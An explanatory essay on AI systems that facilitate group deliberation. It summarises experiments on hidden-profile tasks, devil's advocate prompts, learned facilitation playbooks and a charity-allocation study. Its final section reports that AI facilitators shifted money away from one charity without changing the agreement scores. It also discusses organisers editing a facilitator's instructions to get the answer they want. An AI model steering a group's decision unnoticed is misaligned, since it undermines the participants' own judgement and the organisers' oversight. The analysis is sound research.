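# Trust, transparency and shared agency when AI facilitates group deliberation

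## What an AI facilitator does in a group

An AI facilitator is an AI system that takes part in a group's discussion to help it along but has no vote in the decision. In most current designs it is a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT or Gemini, which reads the group's chat and posts messages into it, called interventions. The facilitator may use an intervention to recap what people have said, invite a quiet member to speak, ask a question, raise a counterpoint (an argument against the group's emerging view, or one that nobody has yet made) or offer a draft of the text the group will adopt. Human chairs and moderators have long done all of this, and designers have borrowed a good deal from them.

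Interest in using software as a facilitator comes largely from the time and money that human facilitation takes. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how the United States rewrote its rules for allocating donor kidneys. Over many rounds of public consultation, patients, doctors and advocates arrived at a formula that weighs ten variables. Medical practitioners and patient groups praised the formula, but the process took 20 years. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026), a position paper, argues that if a model does the prompting, sorting and moderating, each extra participant requires more computing power but no extra staff time. It adds that the price of running a model at a given level of quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year.

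Suppose a town council appoints five residents to decide whether the town should fund a community centre. The council adds an AI facilitator to their group chat, where they discuss the question for two weeks before voting and publishing a short statement of their reasons. Margaret, the chair, and Dev, who works with teenagers, want the centre. Colin, a shop owner, opposes it because of the local taxes it would need. Ruth, a former bookkeeper, is undecided and worries about running costs. Tomasz, who moved to the town last year, has written two messages so far.

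### Talking, voting and polling

The five deliberate before they vote. Bächtiger, Dryzek and colleagues (2018), in *Deliberative Democracy*, define deliberation as mutual communication in which people weigh and reflect on their preferences, values and interests in matters of common concern. They keep the definition minimal on purpose, so that even a bad discussion counts as deliberation.

Voting is a different operation. List (2017), in *Democratic Deliberation and Social Choice*, describes a voting procedure as a function that turns individual votes into a collective decision. If the committee's votes are yes, yes, no, yes, no, majority rule returns yes. The procedure doesn't take account of people's reasons or change their minds. A poll gathers opinions in much the same way but doesn't decide anything. Tessler and colleagues point out that a poll typically covers only a few judgements and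 leaves no room to discuss them, and that its results can change with the wording of the questions.

Most groups that deliberate also vote, and very few reach all their decisions by consensus. List gives the Quakers as the often-cited exception. His evidence on the effects of discussion comes partly from Deliberative Polls, in which organisers interview between 130 and 350 randomly chosen people about a policy issue, give them balanced briefing materials, have them discuss the issue in groups over a weekend, and then ask the same questions again. Participants become better informed and their opinions tend to shift, but they do not normally end up unanimous, so a group would still need a vote to reach a decision.

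Discussion also settles what the vote is about, which can change the result. Suppose a third option comes up in the committee's chat, refurbishing the old library. Margaret and Dev like building best, then refurbishing, then doing nothing. Ruth and Tomasz like refurbishing best, then doing nothing, then building. Colin wants no spending, but if the town must spend, he prefers a new building to a refurbished one. Building beats refurbishing by three votes to two, refurbishing beats doing nothing by four to one, and doing nothing beats building by three to two. This is Condorcet's paradox, which List sets out for three equal blocs of voters. No option beats both of the others, and if the committee votes on one pair at a time and drops the loser, the order of the votes decides the winner. An AI facilitator without a vote could therefore make a large difference by mentioning the library, or by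 proposing which question to take first.

### The facilitator's tasks

Definitions of a human facilitator vary. According to Eastern Kentucky University, the International Association of Facilitators uses Roger Schwarz's strict definition, in which a facilitator is accepted by all the members, is neutral on the substance, has no authority over the decision, and diagnoses and intervenes to help the group work better. *Facilitation in the AI Era* (Beacock and Saltz, 2025), a study by Google's Jigsaw unit with 22 professional facilitators, defines the role more broadly, as anyone who helps lead a structured conversation to a successful outcome. The facilitators in the study agreed that most of the work is designing the process before anyone speaks.

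Once the conversation is under way, much of a facilitator's work consists of small moves. The National Issues Forums Institute's *Facilitating* (2024) describes one called tracking, in which the facilitator tells the group that several lines of thought are running at once, names them, and asks whether the list is right. In another, balancing, the facilitator asks whether there are other ways to look at the matter, so that a member who expects to be in the minority finds it easier to speak. In the committee's chat, a tracking message might list the benefit to teenagers, the tax bill and the running costs. Because the list would include nothing from Tomasz, the facilitator would have a reason to follow it with a balancing question.

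Software facilitators can be quite mechanical. *Ethics Training Agents* (2026) describes a system for group ethics classes in which an LLM facilitator asks participants to press a raise-hand button within 15 seconds, encourages them if no one does, and decides who answers each question. It moves the group to its wrap-up once a stage has run for more than nine minutes. It also summarises, and it selects which ideas go forward: up to ten stakeholders at one stage, then up to eight problems, then up to eight solutions. Selecting ideas gives the facilitator more power than keeping time does, because an idea it leaves out may never come back.

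It is hard to write instructions that make an AI facilitator neutral. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) reports an experiment in which groups had to divide donations among three charities. One version of the AI facilitator was told to summarise, bring out the structure of the conversation and lightly propose next steps, in one to three sentences. It was not to suggest an allocation, take sides or add arguments of its own. But it was also told to support movement towards a specific shared split, though explicitly recognising a stable disagreement also counted as a proper ending. These instructions were neutral between the charities but not about whether the group should converge. Some of the facilitators whom Beacock and Saltz interviewed instead keep a group from deciding too soon, for instance by adding complexity or playing devil's advocate. Whoever configures an AI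 facilitator has to choose between these aims as part of setting its mandate, which covers its task, its limits and who is entitled to set them.

Facilitators find it hardest to stay neutral when they raise counterpoints. A human facilitator who asks for other views leaves the members to supply them, but an LLM can supply the missing argument itself, which the charity instructions ruled out. If the AI facilitator asks the committee whether anyone has thought about the old library, it is in effect proposing the library.

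*Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025), an experimental study of groups making decisions with an LLM facilitator, notes that long facilitator messages fill the visible chat window and may crowd out what members write. It suggests private messages to individuals as one alternative. The rest of the group would not see those messages, which creates other problems.

### Facilitator, mediator and delegate

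An AI system can also contribute to a group decision without joining the live conversation. Tessler and colleagues use "mediator" for a system that drafts statements between rounds. Members send in their opinions, the mediator writes a statement meant to capture their common ground, and the members approve or criticise it. The Habermas Machine, an LLM system from Google DeepMind, works this way. Such a system does not manage speaking time or the flow of talk, which Tessler and colleagues leave to human moderators or other software.

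A delegate speaks for a person who is absent. If Colin went on holiday and left an LLM to argue his case from his earlier messages, the LLM would be his delegate and would not have to be neutral. Tessler and colleagues list representing individual judgements as one use of LLMs that researchers have explored.

One product may fill more than one of these roles. An AI facilitator that spends two weeks in the committee's chat and then drafts the committee's statement also acts as a mediator, and any influence it had on the discussion carries into the draft. Researchers also disagree on the labels. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) divides the field into moderation, facilitation, mediation and debating. Its definition of mediation covers lighter work, such as reframing what people say to reduce friction. It counts a system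 that writes counterarguments in its own name as a debater.

### Where such systems are in use

Public bodies in 2026 mostly use AI to sort and summarise what large numbers of people have written. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes several cases. Engaged California, a state programme, first addressed rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long written responses on a disputed land-use question. Taiwan's vTaiwan initiative uses Polis, an open-source tool that finds clusters of agreement in large groups, to inform government action. In each case, the software analyses contributions people have already made and does not take part in their discussion.

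Professional facilitators have started to use general chatbots in group sessions. Some in Beacock and Saltz's study were experimenting with ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, and reported uses included summarizing participants' questions live and grouping ideas into themes. Most wanted AI to extend their work but were wary of saving time for its own sake, since the slow part, when people listen and change their minds, is often the part that matters. In workplaces, the visible use is the agent that takes meeting minutes, which *How Much Can AI Understand?* (2026) cites as a sign of AI's growing role in discussion tools. AI systems that post in a discussion to try to improve it are still largely confined to research. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* (2026) reports that most of these systems handle a single scenario with hand-written prompts.

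### The parties and their interests

Four parties have a stake in the community centre decision. The participants are Margaret, Dev, Colin, Ruth and Tomasz, whose judgement the council has asked for. The council is the organiser, which convened the group and configured the AI facilitator. The developer is the software company that built the system. The townspeople, who are not in the chat, will pay for the centre, use it or do without it.

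The organiser may well want a particular answer. *Holding this space* (Parry, 2024) draws on interviews with 25 people who design and run citizens' panels for public authorities. One of them, whom Parry calls Maggie, had spent six days with a citizens' jury when the authority that hired her became afraid of a "no" and pressed her to deliver a "maybe". She refused. Other interviewees had seen authorities try to change citizens' final reports, and one authority threatened to withhold payment until it got its way. Parry's overall finding is fairly hopeful, since practitioners can and do push back. It is less clear who would push back in the committee's chat. If the council wanted a "maybe", it could edit the AI facilitator's instructions, and no human facilitator would be there to object.

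Developers have their own reasons for designing a system as they do. Weinberg observes that AI systems for social interaction generally aim to maximise engagement, which favours heated contributions over careful ones. Weinberg also observes that public bodies with few technical staff routinely waive or barely exercise their rights to audit what they buy. The company in the example might want a lively chat that looks good in a sales demonstration, while Ruth wants an answer about running costs.

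The participants' interests also differ. Colin's shop gives him a private interest in low taxes, and Parry heard of two panels on which people with vested interests, picked by an honest lottery, tried to undermine the process from within. The townspeople have interests at stake too, and Bächtiger and colleagues say that giving such people a voice is one of the ideals of deliberation. An instruction to "help the group" doesn't specify whether the AI facilitator should ever bring up a family that would use the centre but has no one on the committee.

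### Trust and accountability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* distinguishes trust, an attitude one party takes towards another, from trustworthiness, a property of the other party. Discussions of AI in groups often treat people's trust in the system as a goal, but the committee could trust an AI facilitator that misreports its members' views, or distrust one that reports them faithfully. Many philosophers also hold that trust is more than reliance. Someone who relies on an alarm clock feels disappointed when it fails, but not betrayed. Whether anyone can trust software in this sense is open to dispute. The committee can certainly trust the council and the company behind the software, and either could betray it.

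Surveys of trust measure only people's attitudes. In *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill discusses a 2007 British poll in which 90% of respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18% said the same of journalists. She argues that such figures give no useful evidence about which doctors or journalists deserve trust. The same caution applies to AI facilitators. According to *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, recent live studies find that facilitation by an LLM rarely improves consensus, but participants widely prefer to have it. If the five members told the council that they liked their AI facilitator, the council would know how they felt but little about how well it had served them.

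A system can also be transparent without being accountable. Transparency means that people can get information about what a system does and how. Accountability, on O'Neill's account, works by identifying and penalising untrustworthy conduct, and by giving non-experts evidence for deciding whom to trust. She lists transparency requirements as one of many forms of accountability, alongside audits, professional codes and conflict-of-interest rules, and she warns that much published information is too complex for the people it is meant to help. The council could publish the AI facilitator's full instructions and every message it sent, and Ruth might still have no way to get a recap corrected if it wrongly said she supported the centre. Weinberg wants participants to be able to see how a system categorised and weighted what they said, and to have somewhere to take a complaint when they think it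 misrepresented them.

The committee still faces the practical question of how to make the AI facilitator answerable to the five members when the council writes the instructions and a company built the system. It also faces the philosophical question of whose judgement the published statement expresses if the AI facilitator has summarised the members' arguments, brought up the library and drafted their reasons.

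## How the AI decides when to speak and what to raise

Suppose Ruth once kept the books for a community centre in another town and knows what it cost to heat. Dev knows that the youth club is about to lose its room, and Tomasz used to live in a town that refurbished its old library cheaply. All five members know about the tax rise. If they spend most of their two weeks on the tax, they may vote without hearing the facts that only Ruth, Dev or Tomasz knows. To help, an AI facilitator would have to detect that information is missing, find a good moment to speak, and choose whom to ask or what to raise. Psychologists have studied this problem since the 1980s with an exercise called the hidden-profile task.

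### The hidden-profile task

In a hidden-profile task, a group chooses between several options, and the experimenters divide the facts so that members can identify the best option only by combining what they know. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked groups of three to hire a professor. Each of the three candidates had a rating of average, good or exceptional on ten attributes, such as teaching and funding. The best candidate was the one with the most exceptional ratings, and the participants knew this rule. Everyone could see the ratings for four attributes. Each member could also see the ratings for two more, which the other members could not. Counting the exceptional ratings gives a different picture from each seat:

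| Ratings in view | Candidate A | Candidate B | Candidate C |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four public attributes | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Participant 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Participant 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| All ten attributes | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Each participant starts with a different favourite. If they discuss only what they all know, candidate C looks best, but if they share all the facts, candidate A leads by a single rating.

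Groups often get these tasks wrong. They spend more time discussing facts everybody has than facts only one person has, which psychologists call the common-knowledge effect. People also tend to mention facts that support the option they already like and to discount facts against it. They find a fact more persuasive when another member can confirm it, which is impossible if only one person has it. Some members leave the work to others or feel nervous about speaking. A group that settles on an early favourite may also stop looking at the alternatives. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* cites a review of 24 such experiments in which groups did much better when every member had all the facts from the start. This suggests that groups struggle mainly because the facts are divided among members, rather than because the facts are hard to weigh.

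### Scoring the conversation

Córdova and colleagues built an AI facilitator that can intervene in three ways. It can summarise the discussion for people who have lost track, nudge a member who has contributed little, or play devil's advocate by arguing for an alternative when the group seems to be agreeing. It decides whether to speak and which intervention to use in two stages, both using OpenAI's GPT-5.

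Every 10 seconds, the software checks the chat for new messages from participants. When it finds one, it sends the transcript to an evaluator, a GPT-5 prompt that scores each of the three interventions from 0 to 100 for how much it would help at that moment. If the highest score is 70 or lower, the AI stays silent. If it is above 70, a separate prompt, the generator, writes a message of the highest-scoring type in fewer than 75 words. Before posting the message, the software checks the chat again. If anyone has written in the meantime, it discards the draft and starts over with the newer transcript.

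The evaluator's prompt lists cues for each score. The summary score should rise when people repeat themselves or discuss several topics in parallel. The nudge score should rise when one or two people dominate, when somebody has not spoken in the last eight to ten lines, or when a member has spoken only in generalities. The devil's advocate score should rise when all three members agree quickly without objection, and fall when they are already arguing or have no concrete proposal to challenge. All three scores should fall if the discussion has just started or if the AI has recently made the same kind of intervention. In the committee's chat, a message from Tomasz that said only "sounds good to me" would barely lower the nudge score.

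The prompt describes scores of 60 to 70 as a moderate need and 80 to 100 as a strong one, so a threshold of 70 keeps the AI silent unless the evaluator finds more than a moderate need. With a lower threshold, the AI would interrupt more often, and with a higher one, it would prompt fewer quiet members to speak. Córdova and colleagues chose the number from the prompt's scale and tried it on pilot conversations. It is a sensible guess that has not been shown to be optimal, and they suggest replacing it with a more finely graded, empirically validated rule.

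The last check before posting gives people priority over the AI. The median gap between messages in the experimental chats was 14 seconds, so if the two GPT-5 calls took longer than that, someone would often have posted in the meantime. A facilitator built this way will tend to speak during lulls. The check would matter much less in the committee's two-week chat, where hours might pass between messages. The cues might also need changing, since the experimental chats had a median length of under eight minutes.

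The AI did not see any of the candidates' ratings in advance and did not know which candidate was best. It knew the names of the attributes, and the version that addressed the whole group also knew which member held the ratings for each one, so it could ask the person with the funding ratings about funding. Nobody would have such a list for the community centre, so the AI facilitator would have to infer from the chat that, for example, a former bookkeeper might know something about heating bills.

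### Better decisions or more agreement?

Córdova and colleagues randomly assigned 138 groups to three conditions, with 46 groups in each. In the first, groups had no facilitator. In the second, each member had an AI facilitator whose messages only that member could see. In the third, one AI facilitator posted to the whole group. After at least five minutes of discussion, the three members of each group independently chose a candidate, and they earned a bonus if they all chose the best one.

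Without facilitation, 15 of the 46 groups (32.6%) voted unanimously for the best candidate, about what they would have achieved by picking a candidate at random and all voting for that person. In each of the AI conditions, 26 groups (56.5%) did so. The odds of success were 26 to 20 with an AI facilitator and 15 to 31 without one, an odds ratio of 2.69. With 46 groups per condition, this estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval (1.15 to 6.28) covers anything from a slight improvement to a very large one.

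Part of the explanation may be that the AI drew out private facts. Groups with a shared AI facilitator mentioned an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without one. Córdova and colleagues used one-tailed tests for this comparison, which detect a change in only one direction and so have a lower bar for significance. But they had registered the prediction in advance, and the result (p = 0.014) would still be significant in a two-tailed test, which would double the p-value. Private facilitators had no significant effect on disclosure, with an average of 1.9 facts, but groups with them repeated public facts about half as often, after adjustment for the number of messages they sent and facts they covered.

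In both AI conditions, members also sent nearly 60% more messages agreeing with a choice of candidate. This makes the main result harder to interpret, because a group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. An AI facilitator could therefore raise the success rate partly by getting divided groups to agree on a candidate. Groups with AI were much more likely to vote unanimously, whichever candidate they chose.

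In 12 of the groups with private facilitators, all three members ended the discussion having seen enough to rank the best candidate first. The same was true of 15 groups with no facilitator. Yet 26 of the groups with private facilitators succeeded, compared with 15 of those without a facilitator. The private facilitators seem to have helped people act together on what they knew more than they helped them learn new facts. Córdova and colleagues raise the possibility that an AI keeps people from discounting other members' facts by repeating those facts to them.

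The experiment also can't show which kind of intervention helped. Nearly everyone with an AI facilitator received a summary, while devil's advocate messages reached 56% of participants in the private condition and 76% in the shared one. The nudges did not noticeably even out participation, since members' shares of the words were about as equal without AI as with it.

Participants liked the shared facilitator better than the private ones, rating it significantly higher on seven of eight questions. Some of those with private facilitators disliked that every member received different messages.

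### More facts but no better decisions

The larger experiment in *Bringing Everyone to the Table* had a less encouraging result. It placed 1,475 people in 281 groups of five and gave each group ten minutes to choose a city for an international sporting event. Some groups had no help, some saw one message at the start advising them to share what they knew, and some had an untrained human facilitator. The rest had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, which posted every 90 seconds and whenever somebody addressed it. Neither the human facilitators nor GPT-4o had any information about the cities.

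Groups with an AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 available facts than groups with no facilitator, and about 2.5 more than groups with a human one, without sending significantly more messages. Much of the gain seems to have come from people who would otherwise have added nothing. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61% of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39% of those with no facilitator.

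Groups with an AI facilitator did not make better decisions. Of these groups, 23% chose the best city, compared with 31% of groups without one, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Many groups had the facts they needed. If they had simply counted the good and bad points that members mentioned, 63% of the AI-facilitated groups would have picked the best city. But each member's own information had favoured another city, Myloria, and a group's choice was more strongly associated with what it heard about Myloria than with what it heard about the best city. Members may have kept judging new facts in light of their first impression.

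Participants rated the AI as more distracting than the human facilitators, though they found neither very distracting. The AI's messages averaged 79 words, compared with nine for the humans, and 68% of them addressed a particular member directly, compared with 25% of the humans' messages. People complained of repetition, broken flow and feeling rushed. The direct questions probably brought out the extra facts, and some participants appreciated the reminder to contribute, but one felt pressured and singled out.

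Several differences between the two experiments could explain why only one found better decisions. The most important is probably what the members favoured at the start. In the hiring task, one of the three already favoured the best candidate, so a facilitator that kept the discussion open gave that person more chance to persuade the others. In the city task, all five started with information that favoured the same wrong option, and nobody was there to argue for the right one. Córdova and colleagues acknowledge that giving all members the same initial bias would make their task harder.

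The measures of success also differed. In 254 of the 281 city groups, every member reported the same group decision, so an AI facilitator had little room to improve results by producing agreement. The hiring participants also had a simple rule for counting ratings and a bonus for getting the answer right. The city participants received flat pay and had to decide how to weigh high humidity against a friendly population.

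Córdova and colleagues attribute their better result partly to the facilitator's design, and they may be right. Their facilitator chose when to speak, argued against early agreement and ran on a newer model, whereas GPT-4o posted on a schedule and wasn't told to play devil's advocate. To find out how much the timing contributed, researchers would have to compare a scheduled facilitator with a threshold-based one on the same task, using the same model.

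### Where counterpoints come from

When Córdova and colleagues' facilitator plays devil's advocate, it identifies the candidate the group is leaning towards, picks a rival and gives strong reasons for choosing them instead. Its instructions forbid it to invent ratings, so in the shared condition it can use only those that members have already mentioned. Its counterpoint can bring back something the group has passed over, but it can't supply a fact that nobody has mentioned. In the committee's chat, the AI facilitator could remind everyone of Colin's objection to the tax, but not tell them what the other town paid for heating.

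An earlier experiment compared different targets for the objection. In *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil’s Advocate*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024) asked 120 groups to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, with advice from a separate prediction model. The researchers had deliberately trained this model on skewed data, so it was right in 66% of test cases overall but in only 48% of those involving Black defendants with relatively few previous offences. GPT-3.5, an LLM from 2022, then argued against either the group's initial majority or the prediction model's advice.

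In some groups, GPT-3.5 posted three short critiques at the start and left the members to discuss them. In others it took part throughout, following a three-step procedure for each message. It first classified the message as an analysis of the case, a question or something else, and ignored everything except analysis. It then checked whether the writer agreed with the position the AI was supposed to challenge. If so, it replied with one or two sentences questioning the writer's reasoning. With this procedure, the AI spoke only when someone had made an argument that it had a reason to dispute.

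Of the four versions, only the interactive one that challenged the prediction model's advice made groups significantly more accurate than groups with no devil's advocate, and the evidence was borderline (p = 0.047). The benefit came mainly from cases like those in the prediction model's training data, rather than cases where its advice was worst. People who worked with this version also gave the lowest ratings to their own performance and their team's work, although they performed best. Challenging the majority had no significant effect, but only 17 groups tried the interactive version, so the experiment might well have missed a real effect.

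People playing devil's advocate may argue weakly for a view they don't hold, and they may worry about how the group sees them. Chiang and colleagues hoped that an LLM would avoid both problems. An LLM removes the social risk, but it is less clear that it solves the problem of sincerity, because the research they cite finds dissent most effective when it comes from someone who believes it. An AI facilitator could instead relay an objection sent privately by a group member who holds that view.

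The missing view can also come from people outside the group. In *Consensus or Diversity?*, Xia, Wang and colleagues started with a Dutch climate survey of more than 12,000 people. They used an algorithm to cluster similar respondents and an LLM to write a persona describing each cluster's attitudes, motives and main arguments. During a discussion, the AI compares the chat with the personas and picks one whose perspective is absent. It works out what that persona would object to, searches a prepared collection of documents for evidence, and posts a card introducing the persona and its counterargument. It keeps a record of what it has raised so that it doesn't repeat itself. The timing is fixed. Participants talk for two and a half minutes, then the software freezes the chat for half a minute while the AI posts, and the cycle runs five times.

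Xia and colleagues wanted to reduce group polarisation, the tendency of like-minded people to become more extreme by talking to one another. They compared the persona system with an AI that summarised the discussion and looked for common ground. With the personas, fewer people moved further in the direction their group already leaned. With the consensus-seeking AI, two of the four groups became more extreme on average. Participants also rated the persona system higher for bringing in new arguments, but it did not increase their respect or empathy for people with different opinions. The study had only 16 participants, all from the same master's course, and Xia and colleagues call the findings descriptive rather than conclusive.

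If the council had a survey of the town, it could use personas to represent families with no one on the committee. Whoever chose the survey, the number of clusters or the documents would then have some control over which arguments the committee heard. Xia and colleagues also warn that LLMs may be biased in how they select and portray the missing people.

### Learning when to stay silent

Designers wrote the timing rules for all of these systems by hand. *Learning to GUIDE the Group* describes an attempt to learn such rules from past discussions. The researchers first recorded 432 conversations in which groups of three discussed a policy, negotiated over money or chose a charity to receive a donation. Each conversation had an AI facilitator with a hand-written prompt for that task.

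An LLM then read batches of the transcripts, along with the participants' feedback and the results, and drew lessons from them. Another LLM step turned the lessons into plain-language rules in a playbook, which started out empty. To test each new version, the system went back to moments in conversations that it had set aside and generated one action using the old playbook and another using the new one. Saying nothing counted as an action. An LLM judge picked the better action without knowing which playbook had produced it. Each action came with a list of the rules behind it, so the system could trace wins and losses to particular rules and remove the ones that did harm.

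Many of the final playbook's 53 rules restrict when the AI speaks. It should stay silent while people are exchanging messages quickly, give way when one member has asked another a question, and wait longer after a controversial claim. When it does speak, it should usually ask one person one focused question. The system also learned what to do when someone leaves, which the hand-written prompts had not covered. The AI should say who has left, withdraw any agreement that is no longer possible, and help the remaining members finish.

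The researchers compared the playbook with the hand-written prompts at 736 moments from conversations that were not used for learning. The judge preferred the playbook's action 61.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The judge's choices had matched human annotators' choices fairly well, but the learning process had also used this judge to select the rules, so the figure may overstate the playbook's advantage.

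They then tried the playbook in 462 live conversations with 154 new groups. The AI took 24.7% fewer turns and wrote 29.0% fewer words than it had with the hand-written prompts. Participants reported less friction, averaging 1.42 rather than 1.60 on a five-point scale. None of the task results differed significantly. However, the share of negotiations that ended in a valid division of the money fell from 84.6% to 76.8%, and a study of this size could easily miss a real decline. The researchers compared the new groups with the earlier recordings rather than assigning groups at random, and people in the later study began with lower expectations of AI facilitation. Every group had a facilitator, so the comparison doesn't show whether either version was better than no facilitator.

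The playbook's restraint conflicts with the idea behind a devil's advocate. Under the playbook, the AI should not recheck agreements the group has already reached, whereas Córdova and colleagues' evaluator treats quick agreement as a reason to speak. One acknowledged limitation of the playbook is that it sometimes accepts a fast consensus that its judge would have questioned. Another is that the judge assessed each moment separately, so the learning process rewarded silence without accounting for the effect of staying silent through most of a conversation. This may matter little when three strangers are choosing a charity, but it could matter much more when a committee is about to vote without having heard about the heating bills.

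### Reflection before the meeting

An AI can also help people prepare for a discussion and then stay out of it. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026), participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot before joining a group of three. The chatbot asked them to explain their view of a policy, separate what they knew from what they were assuming, and imagine how someone on the other side might reason. It had instructions to stay neutral and reply in two or three sentences. Other participants answered similar questions alone in writing, or watched an unrelated video. The groups then discussed one of three disputed American policies, such as police use of live facial recognition.

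An LLM scored the messages on an adapted version of the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists use to rate how well people justify their claims, respect opposing arguments and look for agreement. Across 391 groups, those whose members had talked to the chatbot scored higher than those whose members had watched the video (d = 0.31) or reflected alone (d = 0.27). A d of 0.31 is a difference of 0.31 standard deviations, which means about 62% of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group. Reflecting alone made no detectable difference compared with watching the video.

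The improvement occurred mainly in groups whose members disagreed about the policy at the start, where the difference from the video condition was 0.38. In groups with no opposing views, all three conditions produced similar scores. The chatbot also affected when people reconsidered. During the preparation stage, 30.1% of those who used it changed their rating of the policy, compared with 23.0% of those who wrote alone and 17.4% of those who watched the video. By the end of the group discussion, ratings had changed by about the same amount on average in all three conditions.

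These scores measure the quality of the discussion, not whether the groups reached better decisions. Google's Gemma 4 both ran the chatbot and scored the messages, so it might have given higher scores to habits of argument that participants had just picked up from it. Li and colleagues checked its scores against those of another Google model and had people review a sample of 108 messages. The agreement was good, which makes this bias less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also did not compare reflection with an AI facilitator that takes part in the discussion. Seven minutes with the reflection chatbot might lead Ruth to realise that she knows something useful about running costs, but she would still have to bring it up in the chat.

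## How facilitation changes what groups decide

The hiring and city tasks each had a right answer, so researchers could check whether an AI facilitator led groups towards it, as the one built by Córdova and colleagues did. They can't check the community centre vote that way. The five members disagree partly because they want different things, and no fact about heating bills will settle how much the youth club matters compared with Colin's taxes. Researchers can still ask whether facilitation steers a decision like this, meaning that it pushes what groups decide in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intended it.

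The most direct evidence comes from *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, in which Aaron Parisi and four colleagues at Google DeepMind had groups divide real money between charities.

### Dividing $7,200

Parisi and colleagues ran two studies in November 2025, with 204 people in the first and 675 in the second. Participants worked in groups of three and knew one another only by animal names such as Lion and Goose. Each group went through three rounds, with three different charities in each. In every round, members privately divided money among the charities by percentage, had five minutes to discuss the division, and then privately divided the money again. The average of the three final answers became the group's allocation.

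The researchers ranked the groups by how closely their members agreed, and gave higher-ranked groups a larger say in how to split $7,200 among the charities. This gave everyone a reason to agree without favouring any charity.

To measure agreement, the researchers used Krippendorff's alpha (α). This statistic compares the members' disagreement about each charity with the disagreement one would expect if the same percentages were shuffled at random. They converted it to a score and cut off anything below 0 or above 100:

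score = (300α + 100) / 4

The score measures how closely the members' allocations match, regardless of which charity benefits. Three identical allocations give α = 1 and a score of 100, while disagreement at the level of chance gives α = 0 and a score of 25. In one group, the members' initial splits between an ocean charity, an orphans' charity and a rainforest charity were 50/25/25, 30/30/40 and 25/45/30, for a score of about 2. Just before time ran out, one member proposed 45/30/25. If all three entered that split, they would score 100, as they would if they all gave everything to the rainforest charity.

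The first study compared three small, fast models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini. All three had the same one-sentence prompt, which told them to help the group explore its options and move towards consensus on an exact split. Every group had an AI facilitator in every round.

The second study used only Gemini, and each group went through three conditions in random order, one per round. In one, the group had no facilitator. In another, it had the summarising facilitator described in the first section, which was told to recap and not to suggest allocations. In the third, it had what might be called a questioning facilitator, which watched for six problems: low effort, drifting off topic, uneven participation, quick agreement without reasons, getting stuck between two options, and members giving reasons without responding to each other. When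 it found one, it could post one to three sentences. It diagnosed quick agreement most often, 636 times.

| Second study | No facilitator | Summarising | Questioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreement score before discussion | 51.8 | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Average agreement score after discussion | 80.7 | 82.2 | 77.5 |
| Share for Global Fund for Women, compared with no facilitator | – | −3.8 points | −5.5 points |
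| Participants' messages per round | 15.0 | 14.0 | 14.0 |
| Inequality of participation (variance in messages per member) | 2.22 | 2.39 | 2.14 |
| "I felt heard and understood" (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Satisfaction with the outcome (1 to 5) | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

### No clear gain in agreement

Groups came much closer together by talking, with or without an AI, and neither facilitator had a statistically significant effect on how much. Groups with the questioning facilitator gained 2.5 points less than groups with none, although Parisi and colleagues describe the effects of facilitation as consistently positive. In the first study, average gains ranged from 17.3 points with GPT-5 mini to 27.9 with Haiku. Each average had a standard error of about four points, so chance could account for that gap too.

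One reason for the null result may be that the task was too easy. The median score after an unfacilitated discussion was 100, so at least half of those discussions ended with three identical allocations, and no facilitator could have improved on them. But about a quarter of the unfacilitated discussions ended with scores below 73, which left some room for improvement.

Another reason may be that the studies had too few groups. The researchers calculated how many they needed with this formula:

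G = (z₁₋α\*⁄₂ + z₁₋β)² / d², rounded up

G is the number of groups, and d is the smallest effect the researchers wanted to detect, measured in standard deviations of the difference between two conditions. The two z values come from the normal distribution. One depends on the accepted rate of false alarms (α\*, unrelated to Krippendorff's alpha), and the other on the chance of detecting a real effect (1 − β), which they set at 80%.

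The first study made three comparisons, so it divided the usual 5% false-alarm rate by three. For an 80% chance of detecting the target effect, the z values are 2.394 and 0.842. With d = 0.35, the formula gives 10.47 / 0.1225 = 85.5, or 86 groups, but only 68 completed the study. The second study made two comparisons and was designed to detect a smaller effect, d = 0.19. This required 9.51 / 0.0361 = 263.3, or 264 groups, but only 225 completed it. With the groups that completed each study, the chance of detecting the target effect drops from 80% to about 69% in the first study and 73% in the second.

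So even if a facilitator had a real effect of the target size, the second study would miss it about a quarter of the time. If a group's scores in different rounds are unrelated, the published standard errors put the summarising facilitator's effect roughly between a loss of 3 points and a gain of 9. The result makes a large improvement on this task unlikely, but it doesn't show that facilitation has no effect on agreement.

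### Less money for one charity

The Global Fund for Women, which supports organisations led by women, received a smaller share when groups had an AI facilitator. Its average share was 5.5 percentage points lower with the questioning facilitator than with none, and 3.8 points lower with the summarising one. Parisi and colleagues report p < 0.001 for this result. Agreement hardly changed, so an organiser who looked only at the agreement scores would have missed the drop.

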